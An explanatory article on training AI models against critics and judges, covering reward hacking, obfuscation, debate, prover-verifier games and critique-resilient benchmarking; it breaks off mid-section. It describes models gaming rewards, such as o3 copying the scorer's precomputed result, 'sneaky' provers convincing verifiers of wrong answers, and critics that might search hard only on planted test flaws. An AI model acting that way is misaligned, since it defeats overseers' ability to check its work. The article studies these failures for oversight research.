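# Training AI models to produce outputs a critic cannot improve, and the risk of obfuscation

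## Generators, critics and judges in training

Training against a critic is a way to prepare AI models for work that people cannot easily check, and it involves three roles. The generator is the model being trained, and it produces an answer such as a program, proof, summary or research plan. The critic is a model that looks for flaws in the answer or proposes changes to it. The judge, a person or another model, gives a verdict on the answer, and that verdict becomes the generator's reward. With enough of this training, the generator tends to produce answers that the critic can no longer fault or improve. Those answers may be very good, but they may also have flaws that are now harder to find or demonstrate. This is called obfuscation, and it can arise without any intent to hide the flaws.

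### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and chance plays a part in each choice, so the same question can yield different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. A training program collects several answers to a question, gives each a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

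The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers sampled 16 answers to each question. They scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. An answer's influence on training depended on this score. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. If all 16 earn the same reward, however, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains. This kind of training can only strengthen differences that affect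 the reward, whether or not they are differences in quality.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply the reward. DeepSeek's model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, the training system ran the model's code against test cases. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, the share of problems the model solved on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, not on the reasoning, which was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

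Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal proofs, factual questions with a database to consult, and games with a clear winner as suitable domains. Even in suitable domains, the checker can test only part of the task. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a correct answer was a string of twelve digits, but the checker tested only the last two, so a shortcut that got those two right earned the same reward as a fully correct answer.

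### When no program can check the answer

Many valuable tasks have no reference answers to grade a model's output against. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) gives as examples open-ended research, trade-offs between competing values, and summaries of long material such as the transcript of an AI agent's work on a coding job. DeepSeek's researchers give writing as another example. Developers use a judge for such tasks because it may take too much work to establish the ground truth (whether the answer is correct) for every training example, and in matters of taste or value it may be unclear what would count as establishing it.

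The case for a human judge is that people can often recognise good work they could not produce. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example of a robot doing a backflip in *AI safety via debate*. Few people could work out the joint movements, but most can tell a good backflip from a bad one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The reward model then scores far more answers than the raters could read.

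In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model rates outputs in place of a human. DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers for part of its training data. It repeated each comparison four times, varied which answer came first, and discarded pairs without a clear preference. It then trained a reward model for helpfulness on the remaining 66,000 pairs.

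Human and model judges both make mistakes, some of them systematic. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, point to a bias towards long answers in reward models and suggest that human raters may share it, especially when they are tired or cannot follow the content. Raters may also favour answers that agree with their own opinions. On harder material, competent judges also disagree with each other. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The estimate for human experts was 77%, even though the test used only labels in which the researchers had expressed strong confidence.

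### Reward hacking

A systematic mistake in the judge does more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation, because training rewards the model for outputs that exploit it. Suppose a company trains a model to summarise hundred-page accident reports. The judge has no time to read the reports and tends to trust summaries with page references. Among 16 summaries of the same report, those with page references score above average, so training makes the references more common. After enough rounds, the summaries earn higher rewards but are less accurate. Every sentence has a page reference, including sentences about events that the report never mentions.

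This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured, without doing the task better. It can arise without a plan to deceive or a gullible human, because training reinforces outputs that score above average and discourages those that score below. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a numerical task. The model's code searched the running software for the correct result, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that.

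When a model is the judge, the usual worry is that reward hacking gets worse the longer training runs. DeepSeek's researchers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final stage of reinforcement learning, because they had found that more steps could lead to hacking. Stopping early is a workable precaution if someone can tell when quality has begun to fall. On a task without ground truth, though, the reward may be the only measure available, and it keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

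Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made the problem measurable by using mathematics questions with known answers, which they withheld from training. If the judge's verdicts came to match the true answers less often, they counted that as reward hacking. They chose a judge weaker than the generator because developers may one day have to supervise systems more capable than any judge they trust.

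### What the critic adds

The critic is meant to make the judge's job easier by finding possible flaws for the judge to assess. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI model that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract does what the client wanted. But if a critic points to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can read those lines and quickly decide whether the objection holds.

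This division of labour assumes that assessing the critic's help is simpler than assessing the original work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, giving the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find. The assumption is plausible for many bugs, but less obviously so for a weakness in a research plan.

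Critics can also learn to exploit their reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model according to how many points from human critiques its own critiques covered. The model learned to produce too many critiques. After longer training under a revised reward, it repeated identical ones. A critic rewarded for persuading a judge may likewise learn that false objections work as well as true ones.

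Researchers have combined these roles in several ways, and three families of methods account for most of the relevant work.

Critique models write objections for a judge to read. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human demonstrations to point out flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, which critiques computer code. Neither team rewarded a generator for outputs that held up under critique.

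Debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, turns criticism into a contest between two AI agents. Both give answers and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. The contest is zero-sum, and the agents improve by self-play, each training against the other. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Prover-verifier games pair a strong generator, the prover, with a weaker model, the verifier, which decides whether to accept the prover's answer. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original version, in which the verifier is rewarded for being right and the prover for getting a "yes" regardless of the truth. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models to make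 solutions easier for people to check.

### One answer and its rewards

A programming task from McAleese and colleagues shows what these arrangements reward in practice. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". This looks right on a casual reading, and it would pass a test that tried to open a file in an unrelated folder.

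According to CriticGPT's critique, the test is insecure for two reasons. First, it would let through a folder with a similar name, since "/safedir_old/passwords" also starts with "/safedir". Second, a symbolic link (an entry in one folder that leads to a file somewhere else) inside the permitted folder could open a file outside it. The suggested fix is a different Python function, commonpath, or a more robust method. A judge with modest programming experience might have missed both holes, but can confirm the first in a few seconds after reading the critique.

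Which model is rewarded for this exchange depends on the training scheme. When McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, only the critic was rewarded or penalised, not the model that had written the code. Paid contractors rated critiques, a reward model learned to predict their ratings, and the critic was trained to score well with the reward model. Contractors had usually inserted a bug in the code beforehand and described it, so that raters had a known error to check the critiques against.

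In the debate scheme of Kenton and colleagues, the judge's votes determine the generator's reward as well as the critic's. The judge reads the question, the answer and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the generator should win. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. In the file function example, a judge that finds the critique convincing might cast two votes for the generator, giving the generator 0.25 and the critic 0.75. If the critic had missed both holes and the judge had cast all eight votes for the generator, the rewards would have been 1 and 0. The judge's parameters stay fixed throughout training.

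Kirchner and colleagues' game uses ground truth, which they had because they worked with school mathematics. Their prover plays one of two roles. A "helpful" prover scores highest when it convinces the verifier with a correct solution, and a "sneaky" prover when it does so with an incorrect one. The verifier trains to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Under these rules, the flawed file function would score poorly for a helpful prover, however persuasive it looked, and well for a sneaky prover if the verifier found it convincing.

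Most of the tasks that motivate this research have no such ground truth, so the generator's reward comes only from the judge's votes. After earning 0.25 for the file function, the generator will produce other versions in later rounds. One might follow every link to its real destination and then compare folders properly, which would close both holes. Another might use commonpath exactly as the critique advised. That fixes the problem with the similarly named folder, but commonpath does not follow links. Unless the program resolves them first, the second hole stays open and the critic has to notice it again. A third version might spread the same faulty test across several helper functions under a long comment about security, so that the critic either finds nothing or raises an objection the judge cannot follow.

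If the judge accepts all three versions, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour the one that works. When a generator earns its reward because the critic can offer no more useful criticism, its work may have become better, or it may only have become harder to criticise.

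## What it means that a critic cannot improve an output

Researchers have no settled name for an answer that a critic can no longer fault or improve, and the critic's failure means different things depending on what it was trying to do. If the critic tries to edit the answer into a better one and fails, the answer has a small improvement gap. If it argues against the answer in front of a judge and the judge still rates the answer highly, the answer survives critique. If it points to specific errors and no checker upholds any of them, the answer is critique-resilient. An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a generator may learn different habits from each.

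### Three definitions

Write q for the question, a for the answer, and J(q, a) for the score between 0 and 1 that the judge gives the answer without a critic's help. The improvement gap is the largest rise in that score that any critic-guided revision achieves:

gap(a) = [max J(q, a′) for a′ in Rev(a)] − J(q, a)

Rev(a) contains every revision that the available critics can guide within their budget of time and computing power. It also contains the unchanged answer, so the gap is never negative. An answer meets the target if its gap is zero or close to it. This formula puts the everyday sense of "a critic cannot improve it" into symbols and does not come from a published paper.

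Survival is the judge's score after the most damaging critique. Let C be the set of critiques that the critics can write within their budget, and J(q, a | c) the judge's score after reading critique c:

survival(a) = min J(q, a | c) for c in C

The generator looks for the answer with the highest survival, which is the lowest score the answer gets under any critique. The debate training of Kenton and colleagues approximates this target by making the generator and critic compete for the judge's votes.

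Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define critique-resilient correctness without any overall score. A critic has to supply a witness, w, which is evidence of a specific flaw, such as a counterexample. A verifier with a limited budget, B, then checks that evidence:

resilient(a) = 1 if Check(w; q, a, B) ≠ "upheld" for every witness w that the critics produce, and 0 otherwise

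This gives a yes or a no, so it cannot rank the answers that pass.

### Four answers to one question

An example with invented numbers shows how far the targets can diverge. Suppose a company asks whether its new drug reduced hospital admissions. It did not, and the evidence is in a trial record several hundred pages long. A generator might produce any of four answers.

The correct, clear answer is that admissions fell by 12% among patients on the drug, but by the same amount among patients on a placebo. A critic objects that the two groups differed in age. The objection is false, but it makes the judge a little less confident. Revising the answer to add a margin of error raises the score slightly.

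In the clear but wrong answer, the model concludes that the drug worked because admissions fell by 12% among the patients who took it. A critic cites the page with the placebo figures, and the answer's score drops sharply. That page also makes it easy to revise the answer into a good one.

The wrong, opaque answer also claims success, but bases that claim on a long series of statistical adjustments with undefined terms. The judge is impressed. A critic objects to the adjustments, but the judge cannot follow the objection either, and no edit makes the answer look better to the judge.

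The evasive answer is that everything depends on what counts as help. The judge gives this answer a low score, but it contains no claim for a critic to attack and no analysis to correct.

| Answer | Score alone | After worst critique | After best revision | Improvement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Wrong and clear | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Wrong and opaque | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
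| Evasive | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The opaque and evasive answers tie for the smallest gap, at zero. Selection by survival favors the opaque answer, 0.84 to 0.80. A judge without a critic would have chosen the correct answer, at 0.90, so the critic makes the selection worse in this case.

Critique-resilience depends on which objections count. A careful verifier would reject the false objection about ages and accept the valid one about the placebo group, so the correct answer passes and the wrong, clear one fails. If only demonstrated errors count, the opaque answer also passes, because nobody can show where it goes wrong, and so does the evasive answer, because it asserts nothing false. If a critic can also win by showing that an answer is impossible to check, the opaque answer fails.

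The evasive answer has an improvement gap of zero, which shows that the gap does not measure an output's quality. One remedy is to also require a minimum score, such as 0.80. This rules out the evasive answer, but the opaque answer then has the smallest gap.

A zero gap may also mean only that the answer is a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a very different answer would be much better. To improve the evasive answer, someone would have to do more than edit it; they would have to read the trial record and write a new analysis. If the critics could do that, and could turn any of the four answers into the one that scores 0.95, the gaps would become 0.05, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.75, and the correct, clear answer would have the smallest.

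Suppose a critic could turn any answer into the best one, which the judge scores at 0.95. The improvement gap, meaning the amount the critic raises the score, would then always equal 0.95 minus the original answer's score. Minimising the gap would be the same as maximising the judge's score without a critic, so the critic would have no influence on which answer won. The improvement gap is therefore a distinct target only when critics cannot reach the best answer from every starting point, and then it can favour answers that are merely hard to edit.

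### Critics, judges and budgets

All three targets describe an answer relative to a particular set of critics, judge or verifier, and budget. In the drug example, changing any of these can reverse the result. A more capable critic might notice that one of the opaque answer's adjustments counts the same patients twice, and explain this in two sentences. If the judge then lowers that answer's score from 0.84 to 0.15, survival selects the correct answer. With the original critic, the correct answer would also win if the judge looked up the patients' ages and dismissed the false objection, because its score would stay at 0.90. A judge with a week instead of an hour might work through the adjustments without help.

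Stronger critics can make each target harder to meet, but never easier, as long as the judge and the budget for judging stay the same. The minimum over a larger set of critiques is never higher than the minimum over a smaller one, so survival cannot rise. For the same reason, a larger set of revisions cannot narrow the gap, and additional witnesses can only remove an answer's resilience. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives today's critics may not survive later ones, and suggest rerunning old questions as critics improve.

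Under the survival target, stronger critics may also defeat correct answers by writing more convincing false objections. Marro and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness, so no number of false objections can defeat a correct and checkable answer. A real verifier will sometimes uphold an invalid witness.

### When surviving criticism amounts to being correct

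Under ideal conditions, an answer survives criticism exactly when it is correct, as derived in *RLAC* (2025), which presents a method for training language models on open-ended tasks. An answer to such a task has to meet many requirements. In a biography, for example, every factual claim should be true. Let R(q, a, k) be 1 if the answer meets requirement k and 0 if it does not. The product of these values over all the requirements is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for any other, so it always equals the smallest value. A training program therefore does not need to check every requirement if it can find one that the answer fails.

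The critic picks a requirement that it expects the output to fail. The generator maximises the expected value of R for that requirement, and the critic minimises it. In the biography task, the critic names a claim that it expects to be wrong, and an external validator checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed.

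In *RLAC*'s experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies. Training raised the share of its claims that were correct from 65% to 89%. A rival method that checked every claim reached 87% and used 5.7 times as many checks. The average number of correct facts per biography rose from 22.5 to 24.3, while the number of incorrect ones fell from 12.0 to 3.0, so the improvement did not come only from making fewer claims.

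The equivalence depends on a critic that can find a failed requirement whenever there is one, and on a validator with access to the truth. On tasks without ground truth, training has to replace R with the judge's assessment, J. The generator then learns to write answers, such as the opaque one about the drug trial, that the judge still rates highly after the most damaging critique. A verifier of the kind that Marro and colleagues propose falls between the two cases, because it can confirm a specific flaw that a critic points out, even without access to the right answer.

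### Witnesses and upheld objections

Marro and colleagues designed critique-resilient correctness to evaluate models, not to train them. They expect that people will soon be unable to write mathematics questions hard enough for the best models, or to check the answers. Their verifier decides whether a single disputed step of a proof holds, rather than checking the whole proof.

Marro and colleagues define a witness as something that certifies an error and lets the verifier confirm it from a short excerpt of the answer. A witness can be a counterexample, a failing test case, a mistake in a line of algebra, or two passages that contradict each other. Some fields offer few witnesses. A weak essay, for example, may contain no sentence that proves it weak. Marro and colleagues caution against applying their method to creative writing, ethical reasoning or policy analysis.

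A critic can make three kinds of claim. An incorrectness claim identifies a specific error in the answer. An ill-posedness claim identifies a flaw in the question, such as an undefined key term or two readings that lead to different answers. An obscurity claim is that the verifier cannot check the answer within the budget because important steps are missing, unexplained or too vague. The critic has to identify the gap, such as a symbol the answer never defines. The verifier upholds each claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. An answer is critique-resilient if the procedure ends without a valid claim of incorrectness or obscurity against it. A valid ill-posedness claim removes the question, and neither side wins.

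If a critic could only claim that an answer is incorrect, a model could protect a wrong answer by leaving out the steps where the critic would look for the error. When the critic can also claim obscurity, the model can lose because those steps are missing. Some correct answers fail too. For example, a proof by computation that takes too long to check counts as obscure, even though it may be valid. The definition therefore picks out answers that are checkable as well as apparently correct. A verifier with a larger time budget may uphold more claims of error but fewer claims of obscurity.

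A critic can make an obscurity claim only when there is a visible gap. If every step of an argument looks adequately explained but the argument contains an error that nobody can find, the critic can point to neither an error nor an obscure step. An evasive answer poses a different problem, because it may not contain either one. In the experiments, a model that failed to answer lost automatically, and critics could also call an answer "insufficient", meaning partly correct but incomplete in a way that matters. The formal definition has no matching type of claim, so an evasive answer might satisfy its wording and still lose in practice.

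#### The protocol

In each round, a benchmarker writes a question for an answerer and later acts as the critic. The benchmarker must first answer its own question. Any other model in the pool may criticise this answer, and a single upheld critique eliminates the question. This prevents a model from winning with questions it cannot answer itself.

The answerer then replies, and the benchmarker either accepts the reply or makes a claim against it. The two can debate the claim for up to five turns each. All the models not involved in the round act as judges, and a unanimous verdict stands. If the judges disagree, the claim goes to a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, who may use any tool, including a language model.

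In one round, an answer about operators (roughly, matrices with infinitely many rows and columns) gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm but called it the trace norm, which is a different measure of an operator's size. The critic pointed out the mistake, and the answerer admitted it. Five of the six judges upheld the critic's claim. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, rejected it for the odd reason that the answerer had acknowledged the error.

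Marro and colleagues convert the wins and losses into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method related to the one behind chess ratings. The probability that an answer wins is

P(win) = σ(β − α − δ)

where β is the strength of the answerer, α the strength of the benchmarker, and δ the additional difficulty of the particular question. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the three terms cancel out, the answerer has a 50% chance, and if their total is 2, the chance is about 88%. The fit uses only wins and losses, so no human has to label questions as easy or hard.

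#### Results on eight models

The experiment covered 44 areas of mathematics and eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each area, and 271 of the 352 questions were valid. The four strongest models succeeded in every area, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. The valid questions produced 1,897 rounds. The answerers won 1,226 of them and the benchmarkers won 671.

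The ratings agreed well with conventional tests. Their rank correlation with scores on three mathematics competitions from 2025 was between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ratings from part of the data also predicted 92% of the remaining results, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 65% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can rank models, especially models that differ as widely as these, but weaker evidence that any particular surviving answer is correct.

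Only the model that wrote a question criticised other models' answers to it, and these critics accepted 1,201 answers without making a claim. About 98% of the winning answers therefore won because their one critic raised no objection, and only a handful won because a claim failed.

Wrong answers survive only when critics miss their errors, so it matters how often critics do this. Marro and colleagues compared critics' verdicts with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which they used as a substitute for ground truth. GPT-5.4 agreed with the critics 88% to 96% of the time, even though the same models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly. GPT-3.5, the weakest at answering, had a 95% agreement rate as a critic. These figures support the idea that criticising is easier than answering, but they don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

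Another check is to look for contradictions between surviving answers, because two incompatible answers to the same question cannot both be right. GPT-5.4 found 160 incompatible pairs among 3,779, or 4.2%. The rate was 14.5% or higher in every pairing that involved GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues infer that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. Another explanation is that the strongest models made few errors in the first place, since GPT-5.4 rated at least 96% of their answers correct. The test also cannot detect an error that two models share.

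According to the project page, the most striking finding is that the rankings hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced people as final adjudicators, with correlations between 0.98 and 1. Marro and colleagues conclude that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models. But people had settled only 61 claims in the main experiment, 44 of them about answers to valid questions. A different final adjudicator could alter only a small fraction of the 1,897 results, so the rankings could not have changed much. The models also had not been trained to get past this verifier, as a generator would be if critique-resilience were its reward.

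### A belief that no further argument shifts

An older proposal, Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), applies a similar test to a person's beliefs. One model, the predictor, estimates what a human will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, looks for an argument that will move the human as far as possible from that estimate. Suppose the predictor gives a 60% chance that the human will answer yes, and the adversary finds an argument that would lower it to 30%. The argument is added to the record, the predictor makes a new estimate, and the adversary tries again. The process stops when the estimates no longer change. Developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions.

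The name comes from a comparison with prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event occurs. A trader who could change the probability of the event would profit by moving it away from the current price. If the price is stable even though such a trader is active, it must already reflect everything the trader could do. Here, the predictor's estimate p is the price and arguments are the means of moving it. At equilibrium,

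|H(q | T, x) − p| ≤ ε for every argument x

where H(q | T, x) is the human's belief after the record T and one more argument, and ε is a small tolerance. This resembles an improvement gap near zero, with a belief in place of an answer. The difference is that the belief must resist arguments in both directions, including replies to earlier arguments.

Those replies would help the correct answer in the drug example. The false objection about ages lowered that answer's score from 0.90 to 0.80, and the survival target has no further step for a reply. In market making, the adversary could next cite the patients' real ages and move the human back toward the correct answer. A misleading argument therefore has no lasting effect if a convincing reply exists. Hubinger accepts that there may be no such reply, and that people might find some false arguments more convincing than the true ones even after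 hearing all of them.

A belief can also be stable for reasons unrelated to truth. A human who cannot follow the arguments about the opaque answer will not change their mind, however many they read. One commenter on the post pointed out that the adversary could use its first message to persuade the human to ignore all later ones. The human's belief would then stop changing, and the process would have converged.

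For other questions, a stable point may be unreachable. Another objection in the comments gives the example of a long series of coin flips that the human can inspect only one at a time. The human estimates the number of heads by counting those already seen and adding half of the coins still hidden. Each new coin shifts the estimate by half a head, so an adversary that reveals one coin per round can always change the estimate again. Hubinger replied that the adversary should be myopic, so that it optimizes only for the current round and has no reason to hold back information for later ones. He proposed ways to enforce this but said it was unknown whether they would work.

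The amount the human can read also limits which beliefs the process can reach. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers and the human can check only the sum of two numbers at a time. In a debate, the two sides can narrow their disagreement to one half of the list, then to a quarter, and reach a single number in ten steps. Market making, in its basic form, needs about a thousand additions. Hubinger suggested a shortcut in which the adversary may cite the predictor's answers for each half of the list.

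The shortcut works if the human can trust those answers, but the human cannot check them. A commenter used two false equations to show how it could fail. The adversary defends "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its belief that 8 − 5 = 2. In longer calculations, the human could check that each statement follows from the other and still not notice that both are false. Hubinger thought that humans could in principle insist on arguments that end in something they could check. The commenter doubted that people would manage this in practice, although some other argument might usually break the circle.

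The post contains no experiments. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) later adapted market making to groups of language models. It presents the method as a possible alternative to debate, in which truth-seeking comes from an equilibrium of incentives instead of a contest of persuasion. Equilibrium and persuasion are harder to separate in the original proposal, because the equilibrium is whatever the human believes once no available argument can change their mind.

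## Why surviving criticism might show quality

Survival under criticism is evidence of quality only if a bad answer would probably have failed. The case for expecting bad answers to fail rests on five premises:

1. Finding a flaw takes no more ability than it took to make it.
2. The critic tries to find it.
3. The critic can show the judge a flaw it has found.
4. The judge rejects false objections.
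5. An answer that nobody can examine does not pass.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how these premises work together. Let d be the probability that a flawed answer fails under criticism, and f the probability that a sound answer fails. For an answer that survives,

odds of a flaw after criticism = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose half of a generator's answers are flawed. If criticism eliminates 90% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones, one in ten surviving answers is flawed. If it eliminates 90% of both, half of the survivors are still flawed. A critic that can find and demonstrate flaws increases the share of flawed answers eliminated, while a judge who rejects false objections keeps the share of sound answers eliminated low. Answers that nobody can examine need a separate rule because criticism eliminates almost none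 of the flawed ones.

Training also changes d. Suppose two kinds of flaw are equally common, and the critic catches 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. At first it catches half of all flaws. But nine in ten of the flawed answers that survive have the harder-to-catch kind, and in a new batch with that mixture the critic would catch only 18%. Because training makes answers like the survivors more common, a critic's success on ordinary answers predicts how well it will do at the start of training, but perhaps not for long afterwards. Most experiments with critique models used ordinary answers.

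There is also a theoretical argument for rewarding survival. Saunders and colleagues, building on the original debate proposal, take it from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. A model that copies human demonstrations can do only what people can do themselves. A model rewarded for people's verdicts can also solve problems whose answers people can check but not find. Critiques extend the range further, to problems of the form

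there is an answer a such that, for every critique c, the judge finds c invalid

The judge has to examine only one critique at a time, not the whole answer. But the argument assumes the models have unlimited computing power, so that the critic finds a valid critique whenever one exists. It also gives less support to rewarding answers that people cannot improve. A person who edits an answer has to write part of the solution, so it is unclear whether this method can go beyond what people could demonstrate.

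### Finding flaws with the generator's own ability

The first premise has intuitive arguments for and against it. A generator has to get everything right, while a critic needs to find only one mistake and has the finished answer in front of it. But a model that understood a flaw well enough to find it might have avoided it.

Saunders and colleagues tested this using the same model to write the answers and the critiques, so the critic had no advantage in ability. Paid labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions, each about one aspect of a short story, Wikipedia entry or web article, and the model answered with a summary of up to a paragraph. One question asked about the setting of a story in which the narrator serves a quiet king. The model answered that it was a medieval kingdom. A valid critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, since the king was Steve from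 *Minecraft*.

In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model. The assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws. They found something to criticise in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labelers, and their average rating of these summaries was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions.

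Labelers who see ready-made objections may accept bad ones. To test for this, the researchers asked some labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Other labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% with it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so false objections do not explain the gain.

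This is good evidence that critiques help, but 45% is a low rate for a method that treats a lack of criticism as a sign of quality. Suppose half of all summaries contain a planted flaw, and a summary fails only if a labeler finds the flaw. Then 42% of the surviving summaries would be flawed without assistance, and 35% with it. The task was also easy compared with the work that motivates this research. It took people ten minutes at most, so an assistant could add little.

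More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Labelers found no flaw in more than 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with less than 15% of the weakest model's. But the larger models were also better at criticising their own work, even on just the summaries in which labelers had found a flaw. So critics more than kept up with generators as both improved. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would persist if models were trained with reinforcement learning to produce both answers and critiques.

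A model that criticises its own answers may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) asked models to compare two of their own answers to a question and then give a final answer. Each model was tested on questions it usually got wrong but sometimes got right. When both earlier answers were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 1.1% of the time and Gemma2 9B 13.6%. When one was right and one wrong, they gave the right answer 55.5% and 42.3% of the time, respectively. These are small models from 2024, far weaker than current ones, and they had to produce the right answer, which a critic doesn't need to do, but a critic that endorses one of two wrong answers has still failed to catch the error.

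Training does not penalize flaws that the critic cannot find, so they survive. A more capable critic could find more of them, but the generator may already be the most capable model available. In that case, developers can give the critic more time, more attempts or tools that the generator did not have. Whether this is enough depends on why the critic missed the flaw. More attempts help if the critic overlooked it, but much less if both models share a false belief.

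### Whether the critic tries

A critic trained on human demonstrations learns to imitate people who look for flaws, rather than being rewarded for finding flaws itself. Saunders and colleagues note that their model, trained this way, was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written.

Reinforcement learning can supply the incentive, but only if someone can tell when the critic has missed something. If the critic and the rater both miss a bug, the critic still earns a good score. The planted bugs in CriticGPT's training addressed this problem because raters knew what a thorough critique should contain. To keep the bugs subtle, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. On unaltered code, raters agreed with each other less, and the critics trained on those ratings were worse.

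CriticGPT, a 2024 model from the GPT-4 family, showed that the approach could work on realistic tasks, though it is too old for its results to be good evidence of what critics can do now. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each review. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that earlier raters had called "flawless", though most of those examples did not involve code.

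The comparison favoured the model partly because the human reviewers wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the software library in question. McAleese and colleagues thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models, but they were interested in the reviewers OpenAI was actually using.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems, but were also more likely to contain invented ones and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance when they ran the model. A search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

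reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ, the bonus for each passage, makes the critique more comprehensive but adds false alarms, so greater effort raises both d and f in Bayes' rule. A person can remove some false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments, and the teams of contractor and model caught about as many bugs as the model alone while reporting fewer nonexistent ones. Without such a person in training, the generator's reward depends on whether the judge can dismiss the false objections.

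If a critic does not try to find flaws, its failure to report any is not evidence of quality, however capable it is. Developers can test a critic's effort by planting flaws in some answers, mixing these with ordinary answers, and counting how many of the planted flaws it reports. The test assumes that the critic searches equally hard in both kinds of answer, which may not hold for a capable model. When McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size. A critic that can recognise planted bugs as planted could score well on the test by searching carefully only in altered answers. Nothing in the CriticGPT experiments suggests that CriticGPT did this.

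The debate training of Kenton and colleagues gives the critic a more direct incentive to point out flaws, because the critic gains every vote the generator loses. But it may gain no votes for pointing out a real flaw that takes an hour to explain.

### Flaws that a model recognises but does not explain

People can often tell that something is wrong without being able to say what. For example, someone may see that a smile in a photograph looks false but not know which feature makes it look that way. Saunders and colleagues designed a way to measure the same difficulty in models.

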